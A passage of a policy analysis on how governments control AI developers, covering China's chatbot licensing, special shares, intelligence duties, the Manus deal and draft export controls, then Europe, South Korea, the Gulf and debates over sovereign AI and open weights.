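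However, a seat in a largely symbolic legislature shows a connection without proving that its holder takes orders. The data also come from the early years of Xi Jinping's leadership, before he extended the party's presence in business.

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* that the party now puts political control of companies ahead of rapid growth. They cite new security laws, official party statistics, state share purchases and the punishment of outspoken businesspeople. During the stock-market crash of 2015, for example, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares and ended up with stakes in half of all listed companies. The paper applies this argument mainly to large companies in strategic industries, which would include the leading AI developers. Most of its evidence shows that the party has the means to intervene,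 but is less informative about how often the party does so.

Angela Zhang, a law professor, puts more weight on bargaining and sudden changes of policy. In her model, as summarised in Yeo's review of her book *High Wire*, top leaders hold great authority but leave much of the enforcement to rival agencies and local governments, which tolerate a great deal until an abrupt crackdown. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) adds that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them harshly.

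Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's first AI rules, which covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. But companies helped shape the rules only after the party's long-standing worries about online content had led it to decide to regulate.

### Permission to launch

Since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has needed a security assessment and a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the Chinese public. Officials call this a filing, but Zhang describes it as a licence, and in 2024 she wrote that no other country required one. It works roughly as follows:

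1. The developer tests its training data and its model's answers against a national technical standard.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, with its lists of blocked keywords and an account for officials to use.
3. Officials question the model themselves and pass the file to the national office.
4. The regulator publishes the names of the services it has accepted. It had accepted 302 by the end of 2024.

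The standard issued in February 2024 sets out what officials look for. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first of which concern "core socialist values". In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a separate set on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore has to train its chatbot to give political answers that officials will accept, because a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

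The rules do not cover research, or services that the Chinese public cannot use. They have also been easier on the industry than their wording suggests. Zhang argues that they gave the public little protection and mainly signalled that the government wanted AI to grow. She cites American chip restrictions and China's weak economy among the reasons for leniency.

Regulators have since added narrower rules. In April 2026 the internet regulator and four other agencies issued measures on chatbots that offer sustained emotional companionship, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. A general AI law has appeared in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

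### Special shares, party committees and state funds

China's version of the golden share is the "special management share". Pearson and her co-authors date its first use to 2016, when the party newspaper *People's Daily* bought 1% of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto content. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, has said the arrangement was a condition for Chinese news licences and does not affect its business abroad. In January 2023 a fund linked to the same regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou.

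Both stakes are in units that carry news and video, so they are good evidence of control over content but much weaker evidence of who decides what Alibaba's engineers train. A director can learn of a plan early and object to it, but the regulator could already block a chatbot's launch without owning any shares.

Party committees reach many more companies. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three party members work, though officials long enforced this rule only lightly. By the party's own count, 1.88 million non-state firms, or 73% of the total, had a branch by 2018. In some companies the branch mostly organises study sessions and social events, but in others it has more influence. When regulators temporarily removed ByteDance's news app from app stores in April 2018, the company's founder apologised for content at odds with socialist values, promised to strengthen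 party work and said he would raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

Only some leading developers have received public money. In March 2025 Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, raised 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Moonshot's largest known outside investor in 2024 was Alibaba, a private company, with a stake of roughly 36%. DeepSeek relied through 2025 on money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer. It became the most famous Chinese developer without a known state shareholder, which supports Milhaupt and Zheng's warning against judging control by ownership. Zhipu's funding also fits Zhang's emphasis on local interests, because three cities were competing for the company's offices and jobs.

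### Legal duties and summonses

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist in and cooperate in national intelligence work" and to keep what they learn secret. Foreign governments cite it more than any other Chinese law when they restrict Chinese technology. DeepSeek's app stores its users' data in China, where an intelligence officer could demand it. The law lets people report officers who abuse their powers, but it does not require a judge to approve a demand beforehand. Yahoo, by contrast, was able to challenge American surveillance in court, although it lost.

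The law establishes a duty, but outsiders have little evidence of how often officials invoke it. In June 2025 an anonymous US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, citing more than 150 mentions of the company in army procurement records. Those mentions do not by themselves show that DeepSeek cooperated, because any army unit can download its models without asking. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in China's military industry, and contrasted them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the NSA.

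In daily business, officials more often use the *yuetan*, an "interview" at which a regulator tells executives what is wrong and expects them to fix it. Milhaupt and Zheng describe how the price regulator interviewed executives of two state-owned liquor makers, Maotai and Wuliangye, which had punished distributors for selling too cheaply. Both companies dropped the policy. Officials also give direct instructions. Zhang reports that by February 2023, months before China had any rules on generative AI, they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

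Like the American requests described earlier, an interview can change a company's behaviour without a formal order. But a Chinese company is under more pressure to comply, because it can expect less help from courts, the press or a rival political party if it refuses.

### The campaign after 2020

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". Officials summoned him on 2 November. The next day they halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, his payments company, which was about to raise around $37 billion. Pearson and her co-authors attribute the decision partly to Xi's displeasure, but note that regulators also had real concerns about Ant's financial risks and about competition.

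The campaign then spread. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Three months later the internet regulator began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. Didi left the exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan in 2022. Technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*. Zhang said in the piece that the campaign had produced few benefits, if any, and seemed to have entrenched the already dominant companies.

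The government eased off as the economy weakened. Many investors saw Ant's fine of about 7 billion yuan in July 2023 as the end of the campaign. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A law to protect private business followed that spring.

The same leadership punished and then courted the same people within five years. This is the best evidence for Zhang's view, which she gave in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, that Chinese regulation moves through repeated cycles of easing and tightening. The history also supports Pearson and her co-authors, because no court or legislature blocked the leadership when it chose to tighten. Yeo asks whether generative AI will go through the same cycle, and doubts Zhang's suggestion that American caution about regulation will restrain Beijing.

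### Staff, chips and the Manus deal

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 brought it closer official attention. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports, and that the provincial government was screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. Neither the government nor DeepSeek has published an order restricting travel, so it is unclear how many people it covered or whether it still applies. A travel limit is still a strong form of control over an AI company because it restricts the people who know how to build the models.

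Officials have also told private companies which chips not to buy. At the end of July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, just after Washington had let the company resume sales of it to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Such instructions helped Chinese chipmakers but disadvantaged the buyers, since Nvidia's chips came with better software than domestic ones.

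The Manus case shows that moving abroad may not put a company beyond the Chinese government's reach. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its Chinese founders moved the business to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. China had power over the founders, though little direct power over Meta, whose main services it blocks.

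### The draft export controls of October 2026

China's technology export catalogue lists technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in the deal. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

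The proposal followed private talks. In July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft is much milder. As the commerce ministry explained it to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article from the state news agency Xinhua, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

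| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A light version runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The technology is already public, through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| A developer openly releases restricted technology | Automatic licence |
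| A developer installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| A developer installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence needed |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export banned |

The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on important sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep such tools from people who might attack critical systems. Much the same concern led Washington to act against Fable 5.

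One duty in the commerce ministry's notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), took effect at once. A company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register if the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity, so a start-up planning to follow Manus's route may have to tell the ministry first. The duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. By 22 October, six days after the duty began, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That was quick, but officials may have hurried the two well-known firms through to reassure foreign customers.

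The companies may have won the milder terms by bargaining, which would fit Zhang's account. The ministry said it had heard the views of major companies before drafting, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), and access through APIs, through which developers earn money abroad, stayed unrestricted. But a ministry has good reason to present a new rule as the result of consultation, and it may have reached the same terms alone, since China also wants foreigners to depend on its models.

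The Chinese process was more open than the American one in that the ministry published its list and gave the public 30 days to comment, whereas Anthropic received a private letter that applied immediately. China's draft also doesn't treat use through an API as an export, which is the point on which Lutnick's order was legally weakest.

### Measuring political control of the models

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published a study of censorship in Chinese models in 2026. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the questions many times. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize,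 as a Japanese scientist.

A high refusal rate can come from a model's training data as well as from deliberate censorship by its developer. Chinese websites have been censored for decades, so a model trained on them will pick up gaps and slogans even if its developer adds none. Pan and Xu tested this by questioning models in both Chinese and English. The language made less difference than the model's country of origin, which suggests that developers also intervened deliberately. The method cannot fully separate the two causes, and the study included models that companies have since replaced.

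In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results reflect the models and not filters in the company's app. The center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

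These evaluators had a stake in the results. The White House had told the centre that summer to test Chinese models for party talking points, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also promotes American AI abroad, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A ratio such as "four times as many" does not show how common the narratives were, and US officials helped decide which statements counted as misleading. The security results are not evidence of party control, because a model can have weak safeguards simply because its developer spent little on them. Still, Pan and Xu work at universities, used different questions and found a difference in the same direction. There is good evidence that Chinese models carry political censorship, but neither study measured how far it influences foreign users who ask about cooking or computer code.

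### What the party cannot easily control

Once a company publishes a model's weights, Chinese officials lose most of their control over how foreigners use the model. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone alter it. Within a month Perplexity, an American AI search company, had collected 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics that China censors, used them to retrain R1, and published a version that answered questions on those topics. The regulator's tests of chatbots in China had no effect on this version. Beijing could order companies to stop publishing weights, but it would lose a cheap way to win foreign users, and the October draft would instead grant licences automatically.

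Private companies also compete in ways that a planner would probably not choose. In May 2024, after DeepSeek offered a model at a very low price, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. Customers gained, but the companies had less to spend on research. A government with firm control of the industry might have stopped the price cuts or merged the weaker companies.

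DeepSeek's choice of chips is the clearest case of a company putting performance ahead of policy. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. DeepSeek tried, ran into repeated technical failures even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. It kept Huawei's chips for inference, the easier job of running a finished model. There were no reports of punishment, and officials apparently cared more about getting a good model than about being obeyed.

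The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but cannot order researchers to produce the best model. It therefore prefers to steer companies through computing power, purchasing and standards rather than seize them. On this view, even if a laboratory resisted guidance on military or security work, the state would first tighten licensing and compel access for officials, and would take the laboratory over only if those measures failed. The argument explains why DeepSeek was free to choose its chips. It gives less reason to expect freedom on political topics, where a worse answer does the party no harm and companies have shown no comparable freedom.

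### Refusing, suing and speaking out

Chinese companies mostly refuse government demands by delaying or complying only in part, as DeepSeek did with Huawei's chips and state-owned firms did when told to leave real estate, whereas an American AI company can refuse openly and face the consequences, as Anthropic did. The Chinese approach works when officials want results and can accept an excuse. It would not work for a demand under the intelligence law or an order to remove a model's answer to a political question, because officials can easily check whether the company has obeyed.

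Chinese companies have a right to sue government agencies under a law in force since 1990, and ordinary businesses sometimes win. But the courts answer to the party, and none of the large technology companies is known to have sued over the campaign after 2020. Alibaba responded to its fine with a public letter expressing "gratitude and respect". Under China's foreign investment law, a decision such as the one against Manus is final. American law also shields a president's decision to block a foreign takeover from most court review, so the two countries differ much less here than in other disputes. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi sued in Washington after the Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies. It won a preliminary order within two months and came off the list, whereas a Chinese company had no realistic prospect of winning such a case against China's own military.

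The gap in risk between American and Chinese companies is widest when they criticise their governments in public. A judge in California protected Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon. Ma largely disappeared from public view for three months after his speech. In 2020 a court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property developer who had called Xi a "clown", to 18 years in prison for corruption. Chinese AI executives complain in public about American chip controls, and the October consultation gave them a private way to object to China's own. They keep such objections private, so outsiders probably see only some of the disputes between Chinese companies and officials.

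## Europe, the Gulf and other states that depend on foreign firms

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to direct, so they rely on companies that answer to the US or Chinese government. On 12 June 2026, foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's two newest models within hours because the US government had ordered the company to block foreign nationals (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

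A government that depends on a foreign AI developer deals with both the developer and the developer's home government. It can bargain with the developer over price, privacy and service, fine it, or close its market to it. Those tools don't work on the home government, which can overrule the developer's promises. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU appealed to the White House rather than Anthropic to restore access. Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", although Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024.

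In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained that global networks such as banking and the internet run through a few hubs. A state with jurisdiction over a hub has power over other states because it can watch the traffic or cut them off. AI has very few hubs. According to figures collected by Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside.

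American companies had cut off foreign customers before, on a smaller scale. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Two months later Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions, although India had imposed none of its own. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued.

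The June order did limited damage because it was brief and Anthropic's older models kept working. But nobody abroad knew how long the order would last, and a hospital that builds a model into its work has to plan for a longer interruption.

### The reaction in Europe and Asia

French politicians responded first. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can cut off infrastructure they control. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called on Europe to build its own frontier research, recruit engineers living abroad and use demand as well as subsidies to help its companies grow. It also recommended reserving some of Europe's new computing power for European developers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and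 Britain.

The European Commission had already proposed its main plan on 3 June. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, leaving the rest open to any supplier. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

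South Korea reacted in July, when its science minister promised a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of 2026. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). In August the president's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that controls on top models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

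India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Debate there produced a proposal for a $5 billion fund and calls to adopt open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The Indian government was already paying for domestic models and by August had chosen 20 projects from 506 proposals, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. The Japanese start-up Sakana AI, which used to combine and adapt foreign models, is now developing its own, called Sawara. It announced a defence subsidiary in November.

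Most of these programmes began before June or grew out of earlier ones, so the order mainly gave their supporters a better argument.

### France and Mistral

France backs Mistral, a private company that three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. The state is an investor, a customer and a promoter. The public investment bank Bpifrance owns a small stake, and the armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled systems. The largest outside investor is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips. It invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of Mistral.

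Money limits what Mistral can do. In June 2026 it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion, about 4% of what Anthropic raised in November. On 2 December companies including Mistral, ASML, Airbus, BMW, SAP and Siemens agreed in Paris to work together on computing infrastructure and industrial AI. 김 describes this as a way to combine French models, German manufacturing and Dutch chip equipment, since no single European country has all three.

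Mistral has American investors and suppliers. Microsoft, Nvidia and the Californian investor Andreessen Horowitz own shares in the company, and its data centres use Nvidia chips. Its partners in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris are Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, the Abu Dhabi state investor.

France still gains something from this arrangement, because Mistral is a French company and an American official cannot switch off its models with a letter, as Lutnick did with Anthropic's. However, Mistral's models are weaker. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and suggested that Europe build smaller and more efficient models instead. She is probably right for uses like summarising documents, but a small gap can matter much more in cyber defence, because attackers may be using the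 better model.

### South Korea's contest

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete in building AI models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the target as at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models. The state supplied computing power, data and help with recruitment, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the total budget at about $350 million and called it a "rounding error" compared with American spending, though it also found that training a decent model might cost less than most people think.

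South Korean officials had to decide which models counted as Korean in the national AI model project. In January 2026 they dropped Naver Cloud, whose model used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Seven months later they eliminated the start-up Motif, whose model had the highest score of the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined benchmark. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry said Motif's score made its model the best from any country outside the United States and China.

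Benchmarks counted for only 40 points out of 100. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that experts awarded 35 and users 25, and that the ministry said Motif had done worse on usability. This scoring is sensible for choosing a model for public offices, since a model that nobody uses does not reduce dependence, but it is a poor way to prepare for losing access to Mythos, because the country would miss its raw ability.

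The ministry has since concluded that the contest was too small. Its new frontier project, due to start in March 2027, will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in shares, possibly through a special company that brings the leading developers together. Taking shares instead of giving grants lets the public receive some of any profit. The companies must match the money. The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won of the total on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

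About 83% of the money for South Korea's sovereign model would buy 10,000 American-designed chips, whose export Washington controls. Even if each chip did the work of ten H100s, together they would equal about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The government now aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The older contest continues, with two finalists due in February, but Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, found companies unsure how the government will divide the work.

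### The Gulf's state champions

The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and large state funds, and their rulers direct the main AI companies personally.

| Company | Owners | Chair | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (Abu Dhabi, 2018) | Ruling-family interests and the state fund Mubadala, with minority stakes for Microsoft and the US investor Silver Lake | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Data centres, cloud services and models |
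| MGX (Abu Dhabi, 2024) | Mubadala and G42 founded it | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Investment in AI companies and infrastructure |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Data centres and Arabic-language models |

Sheikh Tahnoon is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. A foreign company that signs with G42 is therefore dealing with a senior member of the government, regardless of who owns G42's shares.

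MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. These stakes give the investors a share of the profits and a relationship with management, but they did not protect Abu Dhabi in June, when Anthropic had to follow Lutnick's order regardless of who its shareholders were.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

Washington's leverage over G42 came from its control of chip exports. In 2023 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to the Gulf, partly because officials feared that China would obtain them there. G42 used equipment from China's Huawei and had invested in Chinese companies. American officials pressed it to choose between the United States and China, and in January 2024 the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42.

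G42 chose the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times the month before that the company "cannot work with both sides" and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In February its investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement that covers physical security, cybersecurity, checks on customers and compliance with export rules. They developed it with the US and Emirati governments and called it an intergovernmental assurance agreement, although only companies are parties to it.

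Microsoft checks compliance first. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could enforce G42's assurances through arbitration in London and claim damages for a breach, so American officials would not have to rely on an Emirati court. The Commerce Department can impose a stronger sanction by refusing the next licence. But its Bureau of Industry and Security has only about a dozen officers stationed abroad, and it learns much of what happens in a data centre from the companies that run it.

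Delivery of AI chips to the Emirates took time. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft holds the licences, rather than the Emirati firm G42. An A100 does roughly a third of the work of an H100, so all these chips would equal less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

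### The chip deals of 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. Under the accompanying framework, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. They also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

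The licences followed slowly. The first, in October, covered American companies' projects and reportedly depended on Emirati investment in the United States. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it would have received under the reported framework.

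The campus's first big project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In December, Kim still described the Emirates as building the site.

### Foreign policy in a private contract

The American government got the Emirati company G42 to remove Chinese equipment without a treaty or a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department controlled the chips that G42 needed, Microsoft wanted the business, and G42's promises to the American government became terms of its deal with Microsoft. This was quick, and it made engineers who work with G42's systems every day the first line of supervision.

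It also made Microsoft the inspector, although Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells to it. If Microsoft reported a serious breach, it would damage its own investment and could lose its licences. The full agreement is not public. Republican committee chairmen complained in 2024 that the administration had not properly briefed Congress on a deal with such consequences for national security.

Biden's officials mainly wanted the UAE to distance itself from China, while Trump's also wanted money for American data centres. Trump's family had business with the same Emirati officials. In May 2025, two weeks before Trump's visit, his family's cryptocurrency company announced that MGX would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The New York Times investigated both the chip and cryptocurrency deals and found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return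 for the other. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Even so, a foreign government that wants American chips now has reason to seek the administration's favour in more than one way.

Selling AI abroad has since become general policy. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with support from federal lenders. The administration argues that countries will buy Chinese systems if they cannot get American ones. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, serves the same aim. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India.

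The June order hurt this sales effort. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. So far, there is more evidence that allies plan to move away from American AI than that they have done so. South Korea, for example, still plans to build its frontier model on Nvidia chips.

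### Negotiated access

Britain has tried to become a preferred customer. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible uses of AI in justice, education and security, investment in data centres, and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The memoranda are voluntary, so neither side can sue if the other does little.

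This arrangement requires little of Britain, and officials learn about models they could not build. The "zero chance" reply showed the arrangement's limit, because only Washington, not Anthropic, could grant Britain an exemption. Agreements between governments can also fail. Britain and the United States signed a technology partnership in September 2025, but American officials suspended work on it three months later over unrelated trade disputes.

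OpenAI offers a standard version of such a relationship through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in May 2025 "in coordination with" the US government. The programme helps countries build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and in return they invest in OpenAI's wider Stargate network. The first project was Stargate UAE. In OpenAI for Germany, public employees are to use OpenAI's models through a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, on German servers that run Microsoft's cloud technology. German law governs the site and German staff can run it, but the models and the underlying cloud software come from American companies.

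An official of Singapore's Economic Development Board said in November that the country was not a suitable place to develop frontier models, and that it instead invites foreign AI companies to test and build products there.

### What "sovereign AI" secures

Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe anything from a model trained at home to a rented data centre branded as national. How well it protects a country that relies on foreign firms depends on which layer of the technology, such as the model or the data centre, the country controls.

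| Layer | What local control secures | Who can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Installed chips keep working if a licence ends | Washington controls exports of Nvidia and AMD chips; Beijing has authority over Huawei, the main alternative |
| Data centres | Local courts and police have power over the building | An American cloud company may own the servers or supply the software that runs them |
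| Model weights | A copy on local servers keeps working | American developers keep their best weights; Chinese developers supply many of the strongest open ones |
| Operating staff | The service can continue if foreign engineers leave | Suppliers still provide repairs, security updates and new versions |

The layers differ mainly in how quickly a cutoff takes effect. A developer can switch off access to a model in minutes, while a ban on chip exports does its harm over several years, as machines wear out and rivals buy better ones. That leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

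Tran points out that a publicly owned facility may still depend on a supplier's software, updates, security practices and prices. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data stored in France, since the CLOUD Act applies to the provider wherever its servers are. Local sites can also be exposed to nearby conflicts. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported drone strikes on two of its data centres in the Emirates.

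Some states that depend on foreign AI firms are home to companies that those firms need for their chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. A Dutch or Korean threat to stop supplies would be serious, but it would also hurt the country's own companies and invite retaliation. The Netherlands has so far used its position mostly to restrict sales to China, under American pressure.

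### Do open weights reduce dependence?

A government that downloads a model's weights can run it for as long as it has suitable computers. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights are the best form of sovereign control because a vendor cannot take back a model the government already holds. The government can also retrain the model, keep its prompts private and ignore the developer's usage policy. Grogan adds that open models had matched the leading closed ones on most tasks by early 2026, so governments would lose little performance by using them.

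The point about withdrawal is sound, because Lutnick's letter could not have removed a model whose weights were already on a server in Seoul or Lyon. The claim about performance is out of date. Grogan finished his paper in March, a month before the Mythos preview appeared, and South Korea's vice science minister later said that the preview had moved the competition into a completely different phase. Open models are still good enough for most office work, but June's dispute was about the most capable models.

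Open weights also leave a government dependent on the developer's next release. A downloaded model does not improve by itself, and its developer may keep the successor closed. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Although China's draft export rules would grant automatic licences for open releases, Beijing could later make those licences harder to get. Officials who adopt a Chinese model must also test it for political bias and weak safeguards, or pay someone to retrain it.

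Open weights free a government from depending on a model's developer, but they do little to reduce its dependence on cloud providers and chip suppliers. A model that serves a whole civil service needs thousands of chips, and a government without its own must rent them, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The US government could also restrict that service if Congress gives the Commerce Department power over remote access to chips, as the House voted to do in January.

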